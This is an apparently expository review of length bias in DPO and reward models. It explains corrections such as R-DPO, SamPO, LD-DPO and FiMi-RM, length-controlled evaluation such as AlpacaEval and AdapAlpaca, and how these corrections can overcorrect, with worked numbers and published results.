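Truncation counters length bias by removing text. Other corrections keep the full responses and change the training loss, the preference labels or the reward model. Several target DPO, whose loss depends on length even when two responses are equally good per token.

### Why DPO's loss depends on length

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO's implicit reward is a sum too:

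$$\beta\log\rho = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} d_t, \qquad d_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, and $d_t$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of token $t$.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.05 in both responses of a pair. A 100-token response then has an implicit reward of $0.1 \times 100 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, and a 200-token response has a reward of 1.0. DPO's loss on the pair is 0.47 if the longer response is preferred and 0.97 if the shorter response is preferred. Averaging the log-probability change over tokens gives both responses a reward of 0.005, so the loss is 0.69 whichever response is preferred.

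Because DPO sums log-probability ratios over tokens, its loss can fall without the model learning anything about content. If the model becomes slightly less likely to stop at each point in a response, the log-probability of each continuing token rises by a small amount $\delta$. The margin between the two rewards then changes by $\beta\delta(|y_w| - |y_l|)$, so it widens whenever the preferred response is longer. All pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so the initial push towards longer answers is proportional to the mean length difference between preferred and rejected responses in the dataset.

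That push probably doesn't fully explain DPO's long answers, because Park and colleagues saw answer lengths double on data where the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred response is longer, and that these pairs contribute more to training as a result. DPO's weighting partly offsets this, because the weight on a pair falls as its margin grows. In the example, the weight is 0.38 when the longer response is preferred and 0.62 when the shorter one is. Long preferred responses can still dominate training because their gradients sum over more tokens.

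Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) give a different derivation in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, showing that the loss has a steeper gradient with respect to the less probable response, which is usually the longer one. But this difference depends on taking the gradient with respect to probability. With respect to log-probability, the two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so the number of tokens is the more convincing explanation.

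### Corrections in the loss

Park and colleagues subtract a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the KL-penalised objective and then follow DPO's derivation. The result, which later papers call R-DPO, has one extra term:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w - \beta\log\rho_l + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a response that is 100 tokens longer needs a reward one point higher to offset the length penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would prefer a response with that advantage in reward 73% of the time.

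Length-normalised DPO averages the log-ratios over tokens. The average is much smaller than the sum, so Lu and colleagues multiply it by the pair's mean length to restore the scale. With $\bar d$ for a response's average log-ratio, the margin becomes

$$\beta\,\frac{|y_w| + |y_l|}{2}\,\big(\bar d_w - \bar d_l\big)$$

(The "length-normed DPO" in their results is Park and colleagues' method, not this one.)

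SamPO randomly samples $m = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$ tokens from each response and sums only their log-ratios. If one response in a pair has 100 tokens and the other has 200, SamPO uses every token of the shorter response and a random half of the longer one. The margin is on average $\beta m(\bar d_w - \bar d_l)$, where $\bar d_w$ and $\bar d_l$ are the mean per-token log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so SamPO differs from length-normalised DPO mainly in scale and sampling noise.

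LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, counts the first $m$ tokens of each response in full and discounts the rest by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the same discount applies to the reference policy, the implicit reward is

$$\beta\Big(\sum_{t\le m} d_t + \lambda\sum_{t>m} d_t\Big)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. At $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the extra text, as POET does.

The methods treat the same pair quite differently. In the table below, the shorter response has 100 tokens with log-ratios of 0.06, and the longer has 200 tokens with log-ratios of 0.05. $\beta$ is again 0.1. The margin is the shorter response's reward minus the longer one's, including any length term.

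| Method | Margin | Weight on the pair if the shorter response is preferred | Weight if the longer is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | −0.90 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| LD-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | −0.15 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| SamPO, at its average margin | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

R-DPO keeps the summed reward that favours long responses but adds a term to offset this, which gives pairs won by the shorter response more influence on training. The other three algorithms change how the reward is calculated. SamPO and length-normalised DPO rank the shorter response first because its average log-ratio per token is higher.

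### Results for the loss corrections

To test SamPO, Lu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model separately on the full UltraFeedback dataset, on 27,000 of its pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and on 27,000 in which it was shorter. Each model's score is its average over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The starting model scored 49.7.

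| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The second set is in effect a Min Length dataset made from ordinary responses. With this set, DPO's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 37.2% to 6.0%. Very short answers would explain the drop, because they fail most instructions about format and content. SamPO prevented the drop but left the model no better than before training.

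Min Length could also serve as a control for these methods. Its labels depend only on length, so an algorithm that ignores length should learn almost nothing from them. A method that still shortened its answers sharply would be responding to length in some other way, perhaps through the end-of-sequence token, which makes up 1/100 of the average for a 100-token response but 1/200 for a 200-token response.

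Both 2024 papers also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and compared several methods on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, followed by the average length in tokens.

| Method | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9%; 421 | 38.3%; 326 |
| DPO | 23.2%; 422 | 40.2%; 393 |
| R-DPO | 27.4%; 377 | 41.1%; 318 |
| SimPO | 31.3%; 375 | 39.1%; 374 |
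| SamPO | 32.0%; 375 | 40.8%; 368 |
| LD-DPO | not tested | 44.0%; 308 |

In each column, the paper's own method ranks first. SamPO beat DPO by 8.8 points in one study and by 0.6 in the other, while SimPO beat DPO by 8.1 points in the first and trailed it by 1.1 in the second. The starting model's scores differ by 15 points between the studies, and Liu and colleagues warn that their choice of judge may make their results differ from published ones. They also tried ten discounts for LD-DPO but list only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that correcting for length helps DPO, but poor evidence about which correction is best.

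In the paper that introduced LD-DPO, the method had the highest length-controlled win rate in all six settings, which covered base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Its answers were 8% to 38% shorter than DPO's.

SamPO's advantage over length-normalised DPO is harder to explain. On the Tülu model, SamPO had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6%, compared with 15.0% for DPO and 14.5% for length-normalised DPO. Lu and colleagues think averaging does worse because it removes the variation among tokens. But the two methods' margins are so similar on average that the gap could instead come from a difference in scale or ordinary variation between runs.

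Lu and colleagues also used human judges. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 480,000 pairs, and annotators marked its answers as incorrect or acceptable. Annotators accepted 70.0% of answers before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. Most of SamPO's lead came from logic and mathematics questions, where it scored 83.6% and DPO scored 73.3%. Annotators marked each answer separately, so they had less opportunity to favour the longer of two.

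### Corrections in the labels

Chen and colleagues leave DPO's loss unchanged and apply the length penalty when they choose the preference pairs. A penalty of 0.023 per character balanced their data. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, so they usually had several good candidates of different lengths to choose from.

The starting model, Zephyr-7B, had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. One round of DPO on its own responses raised this to 13.3% without the penalty and to 18.9% with it. The unadjusted win rate also rose, from 15.4% to 19.3%, although the answers became shorter.

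Chen and colleagues can set the penalty by counting characters before any training, which is a practical advantage over R-DPO, where a researcher has to train a model to see what each value of $\alpha$ does. Park and colleagues themselves used different values on the same summaries, 0.05 in one experiment and 0.2 and 0.5 in another.

### Corrections in the reward model

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward model's score. ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses the Pearson correlation to separate them. This correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1.

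*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, from 2025, argues that reward does not rise linearly with length. In its reward models, scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. If length adds one point to the score over the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards, a penalty of 0.01 per token corrects a 100-token response exactly but takes two points from a 200-token response that had gained only one.

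The paper's method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the curve in three stages.

1. Train an ordinary reward model $r$, which picks up the length bias in the data.
2. Train a small network $f$ that sees only a response's length and tries to predict the reward, by maximising $|\text{corr}(r, f)|$, the size of the correlation over a batch.
3. Continue training the reward model with a penalty on that correlation, and keep updating $f$ so that it follows any bias that remains. The two models take turns, switching every eight steps.

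In the third stage, the reward model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\text{corr}(r, f)\big|$$

The penalty may have a loophole. A batch contains many prompts, and adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the first term unchanged. The reward model could therefore reduce the correlation by lowering all its scores on prompts that usually get long answers, without changing how it ranks any pair. Measuring the correlation only among responses to the same prompt would prevent this.

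To compare the reward models, the researchers used each one to relabel 8,000 existing pairs from Anthropic's dialogues, then trained a model on those pairs with DPO. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers against the starting model's, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. Each table cell gives the length-controlled win rate and the average length in tokens.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
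|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 58.6%; 254 | 57.4%; 267 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 57.7%; 227 | 57.8%; 250 |
| ODIN | 58.9%; 244 | 58.0%; 214 |
| FiMi-RM | 62.2%; 174 | 59.5%; 189 |

FiMi-RM's lead over ODIN is 3.3 points on Qwen and 1.5 on Gemma. With 805 prompts, the smaller lead could easily be noise. FiMi-RM also led when the reward models picked the best of eight responses, by 1.2 points on Qwen and 3.2 on Gemma. The responses ODIN picked on Qwen were slightly shorter, at 115 tokens compared with 125 for FiMi-RM.

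### Accuracy split by length

A reward model can score well on held-out pairs just by favouring longer responses. Suppose the preferred response is longer in 70 of 100 test pairs and shorter in the other 30. Always choosing the longer response gives 70% accuracy, with all of the first group right and all of the second wrong. A model that judges content and is right in 60% of each group has lower overall accuracy, even though it gets 18 of the second group right.

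*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports accuracy separately for test pairs in which the preferred response was longer and those in which it was not. The preferred response was longer in about 58% of the pairs.

| Reward model | Qwen: all pairs | Qwen: longer preferred | Qwen: shorter preferred | Gemma: all pairs | Gemma: longer preferred | Gemma: shorter preferred |
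|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The methods have nearly the same overall accuracy, but their results differ greatly when the pairs are split by whether the shorter or longer response was preferred. The uncorrected Gemma model scored below chance on pairs where the shorter response was preferred. FiMi-RM raised accuracy on those pairs by 19 points but lowered it by 12 points on pairs where the longer response was preferred.

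Equal accuracy on both groups of pairs is not necessarily the right goal. If longer answers are often preferred for their content, even a model that ignores length may be more accurate on pairs where the longer answer is preferred, and the accuracy gap between the groups would overstate its length bias.

Accuracy on held-out pairs can also miss a bias that appears only in new responses. Park and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained models wrote. They take this as evidence that DPO exploits length outside its training data.

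Part of that correlation is automatic. When a policy generates a response, the expected log-ratio of each new token is a KL divergence from the reference policy. The sum of these log-ratios, like the KL penalty, therefore tends to grow with length once the policy has moved away from its reference, even if the policy isn't biased toward long answers.

### Length-controlled and length-matched comparisons

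Win rates also need a correction, because judges may favour longer answers. AlpacaEval computes a length-controlled win rate by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choices, then removing the length term. In simplified form, the log-odds of winning are $a + b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in length from the reference answer, and the adjusted win rate is $\sigma(a)$. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, or log-odds of 0.41, and the length term contributes 0.50. Removing that term leaves log-odds of −0.09, which is a win rate of 48%.

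This is a prediction about answers of equal length, not an observation. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the reference answers, few comparisons show how it would do at the same length, so the result depends heavily on the regression.

Hu and colleagues proposed AdapAlpaca, which compares a model's answer with a reference answer of similar length. For each instruction, GPT-4 writes five reference answers, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The evaluation uses the reference from the same band as the model's answer.

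The test reused GPT-4's concise and detailed answers, added a third style, and compared votes from people with votes from GPT-4 as judge. The figures are win rates.

| Style requested | Human votes, usual reference | Length-controlled rate | Human votes, matched length | GPT-4's votes, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
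| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled rate is unreliable, because it differs from the human votes in the first column by 7 to 24 points. But those voters saw answers of different lengths, and the adjustment is meant to remove the effect of that difference. A fairer comparison is with human votes at matched length, from which the length-controlled rate differs by 2 to 10 points. AdapAlpaca is closer, at about 1 point, but in that comparison people and GPT-4 judged the same matched pairs.

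AdapAlpaca was also used to measure how much of DPO's gain comes from longer answers. DPO had lengthened the answers of three Tülu 2 models from about 190 words to about 275. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Model size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13 billion | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70 billion | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain remained after matching, so most of it did not depend on length. The match is only approximate, because a 210-word answer and a 390-word reference fall in the same band.

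Matching answer lengths also cannot show whether an answer is too long for the question. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model uses more than 500 words to answer a simple question about whether a tweet is offensive. People preferred the short standard reference, while GPT-4 preferred the model's long answer. When AdapAlpaca replaces the reference with one that is also over 500 words, people and GPT-4 agree, but the comparison no longer shows what people disliked about the long answer.

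### Quality plotted against length

Plotting win rate against average length keeps the two measures separate. Park and colleagues made such plots for Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained using several values of $\beta$ and $\alpha$. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the dataset's preferred answers. A method improves the trade-off if it has a higher win rate than standard DPO at the same average length.

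R-DPO with a weak KL penalty produced answers about as long as those of standard DPO with a strong one ($\beta = 0.5$), but its win rates were almost 20% higher on Anthropic's dialogues and almost 15% higher on Reddit summaries. When both methods used the same $\beta$, R-DPO mainly shortened the answers and did not change win rates by a statistically significant amount. The large gains therefore come from combining the length penalty with a weaker KL penalty, which lets the model move further from the reference policy.

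In two dialogue runs tracked through training, standard DPO's win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, by which time its answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. R-DPO improved more slowly, so a comparison early in training would have favoured standard DPO. But R-DPO kept improving, and after two epochs it had a higher win rate than standard DPO, with answers about half as long.

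### When a correction goes too far

A correction for length bias can also penalise length that carries useful content. Chen and colleagues show this by doubling the length penalty that had balanced their data. They tested the doubled penalty on the model's own responses alone and on an equal mix of those responses and older UltraFeedback pairs. They apparently measured length in characters.

| Training data | Penalty per character | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length |
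|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses | 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| Own responses | 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| Own responses | 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |
| Equal mix | 0 | 15.9% | 19.1% | 2,600 |
| Equal mix | 0.023 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 1,848 |
| Equal mix | 0.046 | 14.9% | 10.8% | 1,185 |

The fall in the length-controlled rate matters most, because that rate should have held steady or risen if the doubled penalty had removed only padding.

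LD-DPO also performs best at an intermediate setting, which for Llama-3-8B-Instruct Liu and colleagues found to be $\lambda = 0.5$. Lower values shortened the answers only slightly more and made them worse, which suggests that the text beyond the shorter response's length contains preferences worth learning. The best value was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so a setting that suits one model may overcorrect for length in another.

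R-DPO can overcorrect even when the data have no length bias. Suppose the preferred response is 100 tokens longer in half the pairs and 100 tokens shorter in the other half. With $\alpha = 0.01$, R-DPO starts with a weight of 0.27 on the first half and 0.73 on the second, so it pushes the model towards shorter answers.

The R-DPO baseline in Liu and colleagues' comparison used $\alpha = 0.05$. At that setting, labellers would have to prefer a response more than 99% of the time to justify 100 extra tokens. On all three base models, R-DPO's AlpacaEval answers were shorter than the starting model's, and it scored below standard DPO on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. A smaller $\alpha$ might have made R-DPO a stronger baseline.

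An algorithm can overcorrect for length bias and still have a high win rate. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. In one case, the dataset's preferred response offered to provide some links, while SimPO's entire answer was "Sure!" Yet SimPO won 79% of comparisons with the starting model, more than DPO's 74%. On Reddit summaries, where omissions are easier to notice, it won only 33%.

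The right length also depends on the request. A length penalty that suits a yes-or-no question may remove necessary steps from a set of instructions. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes another 2025 method, ALBM, that adjusts the reward based on an analysis of the prompt. Testing such a method properly would require separate results for prompts that call for short answers and prompts that call for long ones.
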